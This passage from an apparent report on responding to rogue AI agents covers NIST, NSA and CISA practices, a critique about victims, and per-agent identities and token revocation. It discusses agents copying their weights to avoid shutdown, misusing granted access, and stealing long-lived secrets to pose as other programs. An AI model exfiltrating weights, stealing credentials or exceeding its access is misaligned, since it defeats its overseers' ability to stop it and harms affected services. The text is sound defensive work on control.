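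The practices from NIST, NSA and CISA take this approach. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) explains that they are voluntary and intended mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, especially unreleased models and those with reduced safeguards. The practices include credential management in preparation, and advise developers to limit each agent's access, restrict communication between agents, automate policy enforcement, and build ways to stop agents quickly. They also advise developers to watch for channels through which an agent could copy its weights. This is important for revocation because if a model never gets its weights out, its developer can still switch it off, as in the first situation.

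Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that this leaves victims dangerously exposed. The practices ask developers to set up channels for reports from outsiders and to coordinate with those affected, but a victim often has to act before any developer knows it is responsible. In July, Hugging Face was already revoking credentials while OpenAI still thought it was a worried customer. A plan for victims would need to specify who may revoke what without further approval, and how to reach each issuer at night. It could also ask issuers to let strangers submit stolen credentials in bulk for revocation, as GitHub does for its own tokens.

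### What agent identities would add

Many agents use a person's login or a key shared with other programs. Revoking it also cuts off that person or those programs, and the logs don't show whether the agent or one of the others did the damage. The shared Artifactory credential had this drawback, since hundreds of agents with the same key look like a single user.

NIST, the OpenID Foundation and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, are working on ways to give AI agents their own identities. CISA and its partners recommend strong identity management for organisations that adopt agents. If each agent had its own short-lived credential, with a record of whose permission it was using, an owner could revoke one agent's access without interrupting the others. If an agent passed some of its access to a second agent, the owner could use the record to revoke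 access for both.

Existing standards provide some of the parts, including OAuth's rules for revoking and looking up tokens and the Shared Signals Framework. Using them together for agents could lower T in the growth model across several companies at once. It would also make an outage smaller, which lowers the cost C in the decision to revoke.

The benefit would be greatest against agents that misuse access they were given, because their owners would have registered them. It would be much smaller against theft, at least while most services still accept ordinary keys. GitGuardian reports that machine identities outnumber employees 109 to 1 and that about 60% of identities hold long-lived secrets. An AI system that steals one of those secrets does not need to identify itself as an agent, and the service will treat it as the program the secret belongs to.
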